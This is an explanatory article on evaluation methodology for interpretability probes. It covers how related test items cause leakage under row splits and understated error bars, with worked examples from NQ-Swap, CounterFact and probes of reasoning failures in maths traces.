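# Splitting interpretability benchmarks by item family and choosing a sample size from a pilot

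## Why related test items cause two different errors

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an artificial neural network. A language model turns text into lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a stack of layers that each add something to them. Researchers make claims about this process, such as that a model represents whether a sentence is true, or that a few of its parts pick the right name. A benchmark is a fixed collection of test cases for such claims. The test cases often come in groups of closely related items, and these groups cause two errors. People easily confuse the two because both come from treating every test case as independent of the others.

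### Probes, steering directions and circuits

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to read out a property, such as whether a sentence is true. Training the probe does not change the model (*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, 2026). A benchmark scores a probe by its accuracy on cases outside its training data, or by its AUROC, which is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect).

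A steering direction is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a model's activations as it writes, to push the text towards a concept. The simplest way to find one is to average the activations over examples that show the concept and subtract the average over examples that do not, a method described in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to grade each answer from 0 to 2 on whether the concept appears, whether the answer still addresses the instruction, and whether it is fluent. The combined score is zero if any of these grades is zero, so incoherent text about the right concept scores zero. The paper also measures how much steering harms performance elsewhere, for instance in mathematics.

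A circuit is a subset of a model's parts and the connections between them that accounts for one behaviour. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for methods that find circuits. It scores a circuit's faithfulness by replacing the activations outside the circuit with those from an altered prompt and measuring how much of the full model's preference for the right answer remains. A score of zero means the circuit recovers none of that preference, and a score of one means it matches the full model. *MIB* repeats this measurement at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them.

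### One fact, five items

Take an invented town, Hallinmere, and one fact about it. A benchmark for truth probes might contain:

- The town of Hallinmere opened its first public library in 1931.
- Hallinmere's first public library opened in 1931.
- It was in 1931 that Hallinmere got its first public library.
- The first public library in Hallinmere dates from 1931.
- The town of Hallinmere did not open its first public library in 1931.

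Each line is an item, one scored test case. The first four are labelled "true" and the last "false". Together they form an item family, which is the set of all items that share a source (here a fact, elsewhere a question, a template or a problem) and so can't be treated as independent. The negation belongs in the family even though its label differs, and benchmark writers have a good reason to include it. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Levinstein and Herrmann showed some truth probes fail on negated statements, which suggests that those probes track something that only correlates with truth in their training data.

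Real benchmarks are built the same way. The arithmetic task in MIB presents each pair of numbers in six different wordings. Steering datasets often pair every item from one source with every item from another. For each concept, *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) applies 5 pairs of prompts to 100 questions, which gives 500 activation differences. Each difference shares its prompt pair with 99 others and its question with 4 others.

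### Leakage makes the score wrong

Suppose the benchmark has 1,000 items, made up of 200 facts in five versions each. For half the facts, the writer used a wrong year, so the paraphrases are false and the negation is true. A researcher then makes a row split, which assigns 800 items to training and 200 to testing at random, ignoring families. On average, fewer than one of the 200 test items will have no other version of the same fact in the training data.

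A probe could recognise the Hallinmere library without being able to detect truth at all. Because training mostly pairs the library with "true", the probe would output "true" whenever the library comes up. It would get nearly every paraphrase right and nearly every negation wrong, for a score of about 75%, but it would do no better than chance on facts from outside the benchmark. This is leakage, which means that information about the test items has reached the method during fitting, here through related training items. The resulting score is biased, meaning it is off in a consistent direction, and a bigger benchmark of the same kind would not correct it.

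Splitting related items between training and test data can lower a score as well as raise it. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) corrects two probes from its first version, both of which predicted which of two replies people had preferred. The first probe used the difference between the replies, and the data contained each difference twice, once with its sign reversed. Splitting the data by row therefore put sign-reversed copies of test items into training, and the probe scored 84.5%. When both copies were kept on the same side of the split, it scored between 56% and 62%, depending on how the text was cut and which activations the probe used. The second probe classified replies one at a time. For 74% of its test replies, the other reply to the same conversation, which had the opposite label, was in the training data. This probe scored 21.75%, far below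 chance.

The effect of leakage varies widely. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) uses a set of questions about scientists, with several questions per person, and compares random splits with splits by person. On a Llama model, the AUROC of one probe (a small neural network) fell from .904 to .765 when no person could appear in both the training and test sets, while another method fell only from .917 to .908. On a Mistral model, the split changed which method scored higher: the small network led by .867 to .846 under the random split but trailed by .681 to .824 under the split by person. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) found a milder drop for a probe of single words, from a balanced accuracy of 0.874 to 0.841, after it put all variants of a word on the same side of the split. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), where a probe looks for errors in a model's reasoning, the two kinds of split agreed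 to within 0.003 on all five models. A score from a random split may therefore be inflated or not, and the only way to find out is to run the split by item family as well.

### False independence makes the error bar wrong

Suppose instead that nothing has leaked, and the probe scores 75% on 200 test items. The standard error measures how much this score would typically vary with different draws of items. For 200 independent items, it is about 3 percentage points. But if the 200 items are 40 facts in five versions each, and the probe gets either all five versions of a fact right or all five wrong, the researcher has only 40 independent observations, and the standard error is nearly 7 points. The usual 95% interval is then 62% to 88%, instead of the 69% to 81% calculated by treating all 200 items as independent.

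The 75% is still as good an estimate as it was, but the claim about its precision is wrong. This error matters when two methods differ by six points and a paper declares a winner.

Naive standard errors understate the uncertainty most when all five versions of an item always succeed or fail together. They understate it less when the versions agree only partly, as in the simulations of *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), where standard errors that allow for the grouping were about 1.4 to 2.1 times the naive ones. Pseudoreplication, the statistical term for treating related observations as independent, is a much older mistake than language models. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives an example from computer networking, in which a million data packets from one run of one simulated network are a million observations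 of a single experimental unit.

Repeated answers from a language model are grouped in the same way, by prompt. In the main comparisons of *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) draws 50 answers to each of 8 questions, which makes 400 answers. Nadaf uses the prompt as the unit of inference because answers to the same prompt are correlated, and counting each answer separately would inflate every sample size.

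### A family split repairs only the first error

A family split puts all the items in a family in either the training set or the test set. In the invented benchmark, 160 facts go to training and 40 to the test. The probe that only recognises libraries drops to 50%, as it should.

The test set still holds 200 items from only 40 facts, so someone who counts them as 200 independent observations still makes the second error. The family split makes that error worse, because a row split would have spread the 200 test items over about 135 facts, mostly with one or two items from each. A researcher who fixes the leak but doesn't change how the error bars are calculated may get a less biased score with an interval that understates the uncertainty even more than before.

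Counting by family after splitting by row also fails, because it gives a properly wide interval around an estimate that leakage has shifted.

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, applies the two remedies separately. No question contributes answers to both training and test data, and a check in the code enforces this. The confidence intervals come from a bootstrap, which recomputes the score on many random redraws of the test set, drawing whole questions rather than single answers. Kirin adopted the split after finding that their own earlier work on the same model had trained on answers to questions that were also in the test set.

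A family split also doesn't stop every shortcut. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) audited TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and kept the true and false answers to each of its 790 questions on the same side of every split. A classifier that saw only six surface features of an answer, such as its length and number of negations, still told true from false 68.9% of the time. They call this leakage too, but related items don't cause it. True answers look different from false ones across the whole benchmark, however the questions are divided.

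### Where the leak sits in a general taxonomy

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews from 17 scientific fields in which leakage had affected 294 papers. By May 2024, their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. These fields include medicine, ecology and law but not interpretability, so the counts show that the mistake is common among competent researchers elsewhere but don't measure its rate in interpretability.

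They sort leakage into eight types under three headings:

- *No clean separation of training and test data.* There is no test set at all; preprocessing uses both parts; the choice of features uses both parts; or duplicates sit in both.
- *Illegitimate features.* The model has access to something that stands in for the answer.
- *A test set that does not match the scientific claim.* Test data predate the training data; training and test samples depend on each other; or the test sample is a biased selection.

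Item families can leak in two of these ways. The first is duplication, where the same Hallinmere sentence appears in both the training and test sets. A search for identical rows will find it. Paraphrases are harder to find because no two rows match. They fall under dependence between training and test samples. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of a study of tissue images that claimed to predict mutations in new patients but used different images of the same patient in both sets. *When the Wrong Key Wins* makes the same point about its scientists: no exact row recurs, but the scientists in the test set are still not independent of those in the training set. Removing duplicates is worthwhile, but it does not replace splitting by family.

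### The claim decides what the family is

Kapoor and Narayanan count dependence as leakage "unless the scientific claim is about a distribution that has the same dependence structure".

A newspaper that wants to catch false sentences about towns absent from the training data needs a probe that works on new facts, so the test must hold out facts with all their wordings. A museum might instead want to catch errors when a chatbot retells the same 200 facts in its own words, which requires a probe that works on new wordings. The facts should then appear in training, and the test must hold out every sentence with a particular wording, such as "It was in 1931 that...", for all 200 facts. The family is now the wording. A row split suits neither case, because every test item shares its wording with items in the training data, and nearly every one also shares its fact.

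Similarly, the .904 from the random split of the scientist questions is an estimate of how well the probe does on further questions about people in its training data. Reporting it as the score for new people is an error.

A study that makes several claims may need several splits. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* keeps all variants of a problem on the same side of the split to support a claim about new problems. It also trains on four types of error and tests on the fifth to support a claim about new types of error. MIB's private test set for its name-picking task uses names and objects that don't occur in the public data, which fits a claim about sentences with new names.

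The claim also determines what to count as an observation. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a result by Abadie and colleagues that the right grouping depends on how the sample was obtained, not on correlation alone. The newspaper samples facts, so it should count facts. The museum samples wordings, so its five wordings give it five observations about wordings, however many facts it has.

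Identifying related items takes judgment. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the dependence structure of a task is often unknown, and two facts about neighbouring towns may overlap in ways nobody planned. But a researcher who first writes down the claim being tested at least knows which kinds of related items to look for.

### Four terms for planning a study

How many families does a study need? The answer has to come before the main data do.

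A pilot is a small preliminary run, used here to estimate how much scores vary between families. The main study is confirmatory if the researcher fixes its hypothesis, analysis and sample size before seeing any of its data. The minimum useful effect is the smallest difference that would change a decision. For example, the newspaper may already have a cheap check that reads only the text, and switching to the probe may be worthwhile only if the probe is right at least five percentage points more often. This threshold comes from the cost of switching, not from the pilot, which is so small that its estimate of the difference could be off by more than five points.

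Power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a stated size if the difference exists. At 80% power, one such study in five would miss it. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, treats sample-size planning as finding the number of items needed to detect a gap of a given size at 80% power. For a benchmark made up of item families, the sample size has to be a number of families. The minimum useful effect, the chosen power and the pilot's variance determine that number.

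Both errors can spoil the plan at the pilot stage. A leak in the pilot can make a useless probe look worth a full study. If we count items instead of facts, we treat 40 facts in five wordings each as 200 independent observations, and the confirmatory study will include too few facts. A sixth paraphrase of the Hallinmere sentence takes almost no effort to write, but for the newspaper's purposes it would add very little power, and less than a fact about another town would.

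## Pairs with opposite labels: probes on NQ-Swap and CounterFact

Leakage usually makes a method look better than it is, because a copy with the same label in the training data gives away the answer to a test item. In *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026), programs that sort purchases into categories scored 0.8 to 8.6 points too high when identical items were in both the training and test data. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a difference of 0.085 shrank to 0.037 once the test used only new problems.

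Recognising the item leads the probe to the wrong answer on the Hallinmere negation, but the four paraphrases outweigh that error in the average. Some datasets consist entirely of pairs with one positive and one negative version. On these, recognising the item gives the wrong answer every time, and the average includes no paraphrases to offset the errors.

### A probe that was wrong three times out of four

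NQ-Swap, which Longpre and colleagues published in 2021, tests what a language model does when a passage contradicts what the model learned in training. Each example comes in two versions. For instance, a question about who painted the Mona Lisa might appear once with a passage naming Leonardo da Vinci and once with the same passage naming Raphael. The Leonardo version is labeled "no conflict" and the Raphael version is labeled "conflict", but the two are otherwise almost identical.

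Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained one probe for each layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 852 activations from such pairs. When Yen split the data by row, the layer 8 probe had a test accuracy of 0.244. With both versions of each example kept on the same side of the split, its accuracy was 0.56, and the best layer reached about 0.88.

With two equally common labels, a probe that has learned nothing has an accuracy of about 0.5. A probe that is wrong three times out of four must have learned something, and this one had learned to identify the question.

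### Why the near-copy gives the wrong answer

The simplest example of this is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new row the label of the most similar training row. Suppose four questions sit at 10, 20, 30 and 40 along a horizontal axis, and each has a "no conflict" row at height 0 and a "conflict" row at height 1. The two rows for a question are much closer to each other than to the rows for any other question, as one would expect of two passages that differ in one name.

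Now test the conflict row of the second question, at position 20 and height 1.

1. If only this row leaves the training data, its twin at height 0 stays behind.
2. The twin is at distance 1. Every other training row is at distance 10 or more.
3. The classifier copies the twin's label, "no conflict", and is wrong.

The same happens to all eight rows when each is the test row, so the accuracy is 0%. Holding out the whole pair instead leaves the conflict rows of the neighbouring questions as the nearest training rows, at distance 10. Their "no conflict" twins are slightly further away, at about 10.05. The classifier now correctly predicts "conflict". It is also right for the other seven rows, so changing only how the data is split raises the accuracy from 0% to 100%.

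Something similar happens to Yen's probe, although it is a logistic regression rather than a nearest-neighbour classifier. Logistic regression in effect builds its weights by adding up the conflict rows in the training set and subtracting the others. A new row's score is then its total similarity (dot product) to the conflict rows minus its total similarity to the others.

Suppose that each activation has a question part of length *q*, identical in both versions, and a conflict part of length *s*, which points one way for "conflict" and the opposite way for "no conflict". Suppose also that the question parts are at right angles to each other and to the conflict part. The training data contain one version of each of *n* questions, half of them conflict versions, and the test data contain the other version. By symmetry, every training row then counts equally. For any test row:

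- each of the *n* − 1 other questions moves the score by *s*² towards the right label;
- the twin moves it by *q*² − *s*² towards the wrong label.

The sum is *n*·*s*² − *q*², so the probe is right only when *n*·*s*² is larger than *q*². With 426 questions (852 paired activations), the probe fails once the question part is more than about 21 times as long as the conflict part. A new question has no twin in the training data, so every training row moves the score in the right direction.

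Real activations are messier, so real accuracies fall between 0% and 100%. The formula still predicts that accuracy can drop below chance in layers that encode the conflict weakly, because the twin influences the probe more than the other questions do. The other questions have more influence when a layer encodes the conflict strongly.

*Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of a public archive of time series, gives the most direct evidence for the basic mechanism because it reports separate scores for test series that have an exact copy in the training data. On the PEMS-SF dataset, a standard classifier correctly classified all of the copied series and 68.1% of the others. On the Strawberry dataset, where copies have conflicting labels, it correctly classified none of the copied series and 98.6% of the others.

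The preference probe that scored 21.75% fits the same pattern. When Kirin split those data by pair in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, the probe labelled 54.9% of replies correctly. In the leaky test, 26% of replies had a partner that was not in training. If the probe did about as well on those replies, it must have been right on only about 10% of the rest.

### Why a leaky score cannot choose a layer

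Interpretability researchers often train a probe at every layer and keep the layer with the best held-out accuracy. With opposite-label pairs and a row split, that accuracy depends on how strongly the layer encodes the question's identity as well as the conflict. Two layers may therefore get very different scores even if probes could read the conflict equally well from both on new questions, and the layer that distinguishes less between questions will score higher.

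Reversing the probe's output doesn't fix the problem. At layer 8, a reversed probe would look decent on the leaky test, with an accuracy of 0.756, but its accuracy on new questions would be 0.44.

Researchers can also mistake a below-chance score for a discovery, whereas a suspiciously high score prompts at least some of them to look for a leak. The first version of Kirin's paper used the 21.75% score as its main evidence that the model stores preference as a comparison between two replies, not as a property of each reply. Kirin has since withdrawn that evidence.

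Yen applied the NQ-Swap probe to a different task, in which the model breaks a biography into single claims and sometimes replaces a wrong year in the text with the year it remembers. How well the probe separated replaced years from copied ones depended heavily on the layer, with an AUROC of 0.98 at layer 28 but only 0.53 at layer 22. Yen's earlier procedure used the row split and picked layer 20, where the AUROC was 0.63.

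The leak doesn't explain that choice, because the clean split gives the same ordering. Averaged over 20 splits by example, accuracy on NQ-Swap was 0.88 at layer 20 and 0.82 at layer 28. Removing the leak makes NQ-Swap accuracy a valid measure of performance on held-out examples, but that accuracy still doesn't predict which layer works on biographies. The 0.98 is also less impressive than it sounds, since random directions at layer 28 had AUROCs from 0.09 to 0.91. Yen concludes that no rule for picking the layer was reliable here.

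### RAPTOR's lead over xRFM

Leakage of this kind would do less harm if it lowered every method's score equally. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides a test of whether it does. The paper's probe, also called RAPTOR, is a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. The researcher tunes the strength of the penalty on validation data, separate from the training and test data. The paper compares the probe with methods including GCS, which represents a concept as a distribution over directions instead of a single one, and xRFM. *xRFM* (2025) describes that method as a tree that divides the data, with a kernel machine (a predictor based on similarity to training rows) at the end of each branch.

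The main benchmark covers six language models and six datasets. Gao and colleagues randomly split each dataset by row, using five different seeds. For each split, they pick the layer with the best validation accuracy and report its test accuracy. In an appendix, they repeat this with family splits for two datasets of true and false statements. They keep all rows about the same subject together in CounterFact, and all rows about the same city together in Cities, which has statements of the form "The city of Baghdad is in China".

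The CounterFact results below are accuracies in percent. The family-split columns are the six-model means that Gao and colleagues report, and the row-split columns are averages of their figures for the six models.

| Method | Best layer, row split | Best layer, family split | All layers, row split | All layers, family split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAPTOR | 84.27 | 85.76 | 75.39 | 79.35 |
| xRFM | 82.32 | 85.75 | 73.82 | 79.44 |
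| GCS | 82.46 | 83.01 | 71.74 | 72.60 |

Under row splits, RAPTOR leads xRFM by 1.94 points at the best layer. Under family splits, it leads by 0.01 points, with a 95% interval from −0.59 to 0.61. xRFM is level with GCS under row splits but leads GCS by 2.74 points under family splits.

The individual models show the same pattern as the average. RAPTOR was ahead of xRFM on all six models under row splits, but under family splits it was ahead on only two, level on one and behind on three. On Qwen2.5-3B, the smallest model, RAPTOR went from 4.18 points ahead to 0.95 points behind.

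The choice of split also affects the paper's overall comparison. Averaged across all six datasets, RAPTOR's best-layer accuracy is 86.64% and xRFM's is 86.37%, a lead of 0.28 points before rounding. CounterFact alone contributes 0.32 points (1.94 divided by six), more than the entire lead. If the family-split result for CounterFact replaces the row-split result, the two methods are level. Gao and colleagues rightly note in their appendix that the choice of split can substantially affect the relative accuracy of probes, but their main comparison still uses row splits.

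RAPTOR can still be a reasonable choice. It trains faster than xRFM, and the direction it finds changes less when one drops a random fifth of the training data. Someone who wants a direction for steering may care more about those properties than about accuracy. But the claim that RAPTOR is also more accurate than xRFM on CounterFact doesn't hold for new subjects.

On Cities, all three methods score between 99.2% and 99.5% at the best layer under either split, which leaves hardly any room for a change. The averages over all layers are more informative. On average, xRFM leads RAPTOR by 2.40 points with row splits and by 1.29 with family splits.

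For the tie on CounterFact, the interval around 0.01 is probably too narrow, so a true difference of one point in either direction is harder to rule out than it looks. The interval is computed from five differences, one for each seed, and every seed splits the same subjects. If these subjects happen to suit xRFM, they suit it in all five splits, and the interval doesn't reflect how the result would vary with other subjects. The five training sets also overlap heavily. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* describes the same problem in cross-validation, where tests that treat overlapping folds as independent produce too many false positives.

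### Are opposite-label rows the cause?

Every accuracy in the table is higher under the family split, although that split is supposed to be the harder test. If the related rows had shared a label, removing them from the training data should have lowered the scores. The amount of training data doesn't explain the rise, because both designs use about 64% of the data for training, 16% for validation and 20% for testing.

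Opposite labels within each pair would explain this. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built the Cities dataset with one true and one false statement for each city. They also adapted CounterFact by taking a true and a false version of each statement. The original CounterFact dataset, from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), makes this easy because each record contains a subject, the true answer and a false substitute.

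Gao and colleagues take Cities from *Exploring Concept Depth* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which took it from Marks and Tegmark and used 1,496 statements. The opposite-label pairs are therefore close to certain for Cities, but they are inferred for CounterFact. Gao and colleagues steer "from truth to lie" on CounterFact, so its labels are presumably true and false, but this doesn't establish that each subject has one true and one false statement.

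The pattern of the rises also fits the formula, which predicts more damage where the signal is weak. On CounterFact, the average over all layers rose more than the best layer did for all three methods. For xRFM, the best-layer gain was 5.64 points on Qwen2.5-3B, where its accuracy was lowest, and 1.31 points on Llama-3.1-70B, where its accuracy was highest.

The sample size fits this explanation less well. Jin and colleagues used 4,000 CounterFact statements, and Marks and Tegmark's version has 31,960. If someone drew the 4,000 one at a time, only about one in eight would have its twin in the sample, so the leak would have to do a lot of damage through very few rows. The explanation fits much better if they sampled whole pairs.

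It is also unclear why twins should reduce xRFM's accuracy more than RAPTOR's. A kernel method relies on similar rows, as the nearest-neighbour classifier does, which could make it more likely to give a test row its twin's label. This would explain the result on CounterFact but not on Cities, where the average over all layers rose by 1.62 points for RAPTOR and only 0.52 for xRFM. RAPTOR also adds the validation rows to its training data for the final fit, and xRFM does not. With complete pairs, about 80% of RAPTOR's test rows would therefore have a twin in the data used for the fit, against 64% of xRFM's. This difference should have made the effect larger for RAPTOR on both datasets.

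Gao and colleagues don't test any of these explanations, so opposite labels remain a hypothesis, though a good one. If it is right, it could also affect Jin and colleagues' conclusion that CounterFact is a more complex task than Cities, which they base partly on their probes needing deeper layers to do well on CounterFact. If they split their data by row and the pairs were complete, the leak would have lowered the scores of the early layers most, and the split would explain some of the apparent need for deeper layers.

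The existing activations and probes are enough to test the hypothesis. On the existing row splits, one would score the test rows that have an opposite-label twin in the training data separately from the rest, as the audit of time series did. If the hypothesis is right, the rows with a twin should score far lower than the rest and account for most of xRFM's deficit.

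## Several attempts at one problem: probes of reasoning failures

The two versions of an NQ-Swap question always have opposite labels, but a model's attempts at one maths problem may be all correct, all incorrect or mixed. A related attempt in the training data therefore reveals something about a test attempt without determining its label. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* is a good test of how much this matters, because the researchers trained the same probe under both kinds of split and decided in advance how large an effect had to be to count.

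### Three kinds of failed attempt

The researchers gave 35,854 hard maths problems to two language models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which have about 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each model attempted 146 of the problems eight times and the rest four times, for a total of 144,000 attempts per model. A trace is the reasoning a model writes in one attempt. Here each trace is an item, and each problem is an item family.

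About 20% of the 4B model's traces and 17% of the 8B model's end in a wrong answer. To find out what went wrong, the researchers returned to several points in each failed trace and had the model continue afresh from there, usually 8 times and sometimes 16. They call a trace recoverable at a point if more than 10% of the continuations from that point, or from any later one they checked, reach the right answer. Failed traces then fall into three groups:

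- A *capability gap* is not recoverable even from the bare problem.
- A *PIT* is recoverable at first but not after some step, for instance one that introduces a sign error.
- A *near miss* is recoverable at every point the researchers checked, although it ended in a wrong answer.

Near misses are rare. They make up about 5% of the 4B model's failures, against 56% for capability gaps and 39% for PITs.

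The main probe reads activations from layers 23 and 24 at each step of a trace and predicts the probability that the final answer will be right. It is trained only on whether each answer was right, not on the three groups. It passes a trace if its prediction at the last step is at least 50%. The researchers wanted to know whether it wrongly passes some kinds of failure more often than others, because a near miss calls for another attempt and a capability gap probably doesn't. On new problems with the 8B model, it passed 81% of PITs but only 47% of near misses.

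Those two groups also differ in other ways, such as trace length, so the researchers fitted a model that uses a failed trace's group, its length, the position of its answer, the difficulty of the problem, and the best success rate at any point they checked to predict whether the probe passes the trace. They then calculated the average change in the predicted pass rate when the group changes from near miss to PIT and everything else stays the same. This adjusted difference is 12.5 percentage points at 8B and 3.7 at 4B.

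### Two thresholds fixed in advance

Before evaluating any probes, the researchers set two thresholds. The adjusted difference counts as an effect only if it exceeds 0.08, or 8 percentage points. A probe counts as using information in the activations only if its AUROC exceeds that of the best method that doesn't use activations by at least 0.05, and the interval for this difference excludes zero. For the main probe, AUROC measures how well it ranks correct traces above incorrect ones.

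The second threshold changed how the researchers reported their main probe, which fell short of it. At 4B the probe's AUROC is 0.814, compared with 0.778 for a classifier that uses only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checks its work. The lead is 0.035, with an interval from 0.032 to 0.039. With about 120,000 held-out traces, almost any lead will have an interval that excludes zero, so without the threshold this result would have looked like a clear success.

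A result close to a fixed threshold is still uncertain. Another classifier in the study reads one failed trace per problem and separates capability gaps from PITs. It beats the best method without activations by 0.055 on the 8B model and 0.049 on the 4B model, so only the 8B result meets the 0.05 margin. Reordering the rows of the same data can change one competing method's AUROC by about 0.01, so the researchers are right not to claim that the two models differ here.

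### How many test traces have a sibling in training

The study's main results use a family split by problem. For comparison, the researchers trained the probe with a row split, which assigned 70% of traces to training and 30% to testing and kept the proportion of correct answers the same in both sets.

It's easy to work out how many test traces then have a sibling in training. Suppose every problem has *m* traces and a share *t* of all traces goes to training. A test trace has *m* − 1 siblings. Each of them stays out of training with probability 1 − *t*, so all of them stay out with probability (1 − *t*)^(*m* − 1). The share of test traces with at least one sibling in training is therefore

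1 − (1 − *t*)^(*m* − 1).

For *m* = 4 and *t* = 0.7, this is 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3%. The researchers report 97.6%. The 146 problems with eight traces raise the expected figure by only 0.02 points, so they don't explain the gap. One random split would typically land within about 0.15 points of the expected figure, so the gap is rather large for chance, but still plausible.

Changing the proportions of the split doesn't help much. With half the traces in training, 87.5% of test traces would still have a sibling in the training set. Getting that figure below 10% would mean training on fewer than 3.5% of the traces. With only two traces per problem, the overlap equals the share of traces used for training, so a 70/30 split gives 70%.

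### What the leak changed

The formula gives the share of test traces that could benefit from a leak, but not the size of the benefit. With one important exception, the study's results under the two splits differ much less than an overlap of 97.6% might suggest.

| | 4B, row split | 4B, family split | 8B, row split | 8B, family split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, correct against incorrect | 0.817 | 0.814 | 0.817 | 0.809 |
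| Capability gaps passed | 71.7% | 71.7% | 79.5% | 79.7% |
| PITs passed | 74.2% | 71.4% | 82.3% | 81.5% |
| Near misses passed | 46.9% | 49.0% | 52.2% | 46.6% |
| Adjusted difference, PITs minus near misses | 0.085 | 0.037 | 0.119 | 0.125 |

The exception is the adjusted difference at 4B, which is 0.085 under the row split, above the threshold of 0.08, but only 0.037 under the family split. A researcher who used only the row split would have reported the effect for both models, although the family split supports it only at 8B.

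The intervals, which the researchers calculate by resampling whole problems, make the contrast between the two splits slightly less clear. The row-split interval runs from 0.061 to 0.110, so only the point estimate is above the 0.08 threshold. The family-split interval runs from 0.012 to 0.064, entirely below the threshold, but this result depends somewhat on which problems are included. Without the problems whose reference answer is yes, no or a letter, which account for 47% of the 4B model's failures, the family-split interval widens to between 0.009 and 0.085, which includes 0.08.

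The AUROC barely moved when the adjusted difference more than doubled, for two reasons. First, near misses are only about 1% of the held-out traces at 4B, so a change in how the probe scores them hardly affects an average over all traces, though it directly affects a comparison between near misses and PITs. Second, the adjusted difference is much smaller than the unadjusted one. Before adjustment, the gap between PITs and near misses at 4B is 22 points under the family split and 27 under the row split. That five-point shift is modest relative to 22 but larger than the 3.7 points that remain after adjustment.

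At 8B, the adjusted difference was above the threshold under both splits and changed by less than one point between them. However, the leak still distorted the results in ways the adjusted difference didn't show. The probe passed 52.2% of near misses under the row split and 46.6% under the family split, and the unadjusted gap was about five points smaller with the leak.

It's less clear that recognising problems caused the whole change at 4B. If the probe had memorised how other attempts at a problem turned out, it should have passed fewer capability gaps, because other attempts at those problems should mostly fail too, but its pass rate on them stayed at 71.7%. It should also have passed more near misses, because other attempts at those problems succeed more often. That happened at 8B but not at 4B.

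Some of the change could be ordinary variation between training runs, which redrawing the test problems doesn't capture. Under the family split, changing only the loss function (the measure of error that training minimises) moved the adjusted difference at 4B from 0.037 to 0.052, about a third of the change between the two splits. Training the probe several times under each split and comparing the spread of the adjusted differences would show how much the leak contributed. The family-split figure is the right one for a claim about new problems, however large that contribution was.

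### Removing leaked items makes the test smaller

The same study has another leak, in its test of whether probes can find the step at which a PIT stops being recoverable. The researchers trained one probe on the success rates of the continuations and another only on final answers. Of the 818 PITs in the test set, between 528 and 565, depending on the random seed, were also in the first probe's training data.

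On all 818 traces, the first probe found the step (to within two steps) more often than the second, by 6.1 percentage points (interval 2.9 to 9.3). The researchers then kept only traces from problems absent from the first probe's training data, which left 205 to 242 per seed. The average lead was still 6.0 points, but the smaller sample widened the intervals, and only one of the five seeds had an interval that excluded zero.

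In a second version, both probes also received statistics about the model's next-word predictions. The first probe led by 4.3 points on all 818 traces but trailed by 0.2 points on the held-out problems. This time the lead itself disappeared, as expected if it came from the leak. Reporting only that the lead was "no longer significant" would have hidden the difference between the two cases.

Neither comparison is fully reliable, because nobody recorded which traces the second probe was trained on. Both probes also did worse than a rule that guesses a late step from the length of the trace.

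### Exact copies give away far more

Each attempt at a problem has its own wording, mistakes and label. Siblings can be much more alike than that, as with the sign-reversed differences between replies that gave one probe in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* a score of 84.5%. For a linear probe without a constant term, "this difference means the first reply won" and "the reversed difference means the second reply won" are the same condition on the weights. A test row whose reversed copy is in the training set is therefore effectively a training row.

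The leak could also raise the score a lot because the true signal was weak. A probe that scores 61.5% on new pairs makes many errors that memorizing pairs can correct.

The paper's most striking correction has a different cause. A larger network's measured rate of picking the preferred reply fell from 95.2% to 64.7% after correction. The original test always showed the preferred reply first, and the network had learned to favour whichever reply came first. It scored 94.9% in a rerun of that test and 19.2% with the order swapped. Splitting by family would not have helped. The remedy was to score every pair in both orders.

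In the later study of reasoning, Kirin reports a smaller correction. A probe that picks the best of several candidate answers scored 0.669 on a split that 195 maths items had crossed, and 0.627 without them. Those items had identifiers made from row numbers, and the same number occurred in several subjects. Leakage may not explain the full 0.042 difference, because Kirin also changed the rule for ties, which lowered related scores by 0.006 to 0.008, and because two problems with the same row number in different subjects may have nothing else in common. The case is still a good reason to check that a family identifier refers to only one family.

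### Recognising a hard problem

A family split prevents a probe from relying on memorized problems, but the probe can still use a new problem's difficulty to predict that the answer will be wrong, without detecting anything about the reasoning. This undermines a claim that the probe measures the quality of the reasoning, though it isn't leakage, because difficulty also predicts errors on new problems.

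Kirin tested for this with logic puzzles. The probe read only the first 48 tokens (words or parts of words) of answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. On the first set of puzzles, its AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its own words. On a second set of 1,164 puzzles, Kirin added six facts about each puzzle, such as the length of the proof, to the confidence measure. That baseline reached 0.681, and the probe reached 0.683.

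Comparing answers within a family is a better test, because two answers to the same puzzle have the same difficulty. Kirin therefore paired a correct answer with an incorrect one to the same puzzle. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. So the probe detects something beyond difficulty, at least for these puzzles. On grade-school maths problems, it scored the correct answer higher in 53% of 253 pairs, with an interval that includes 50%.

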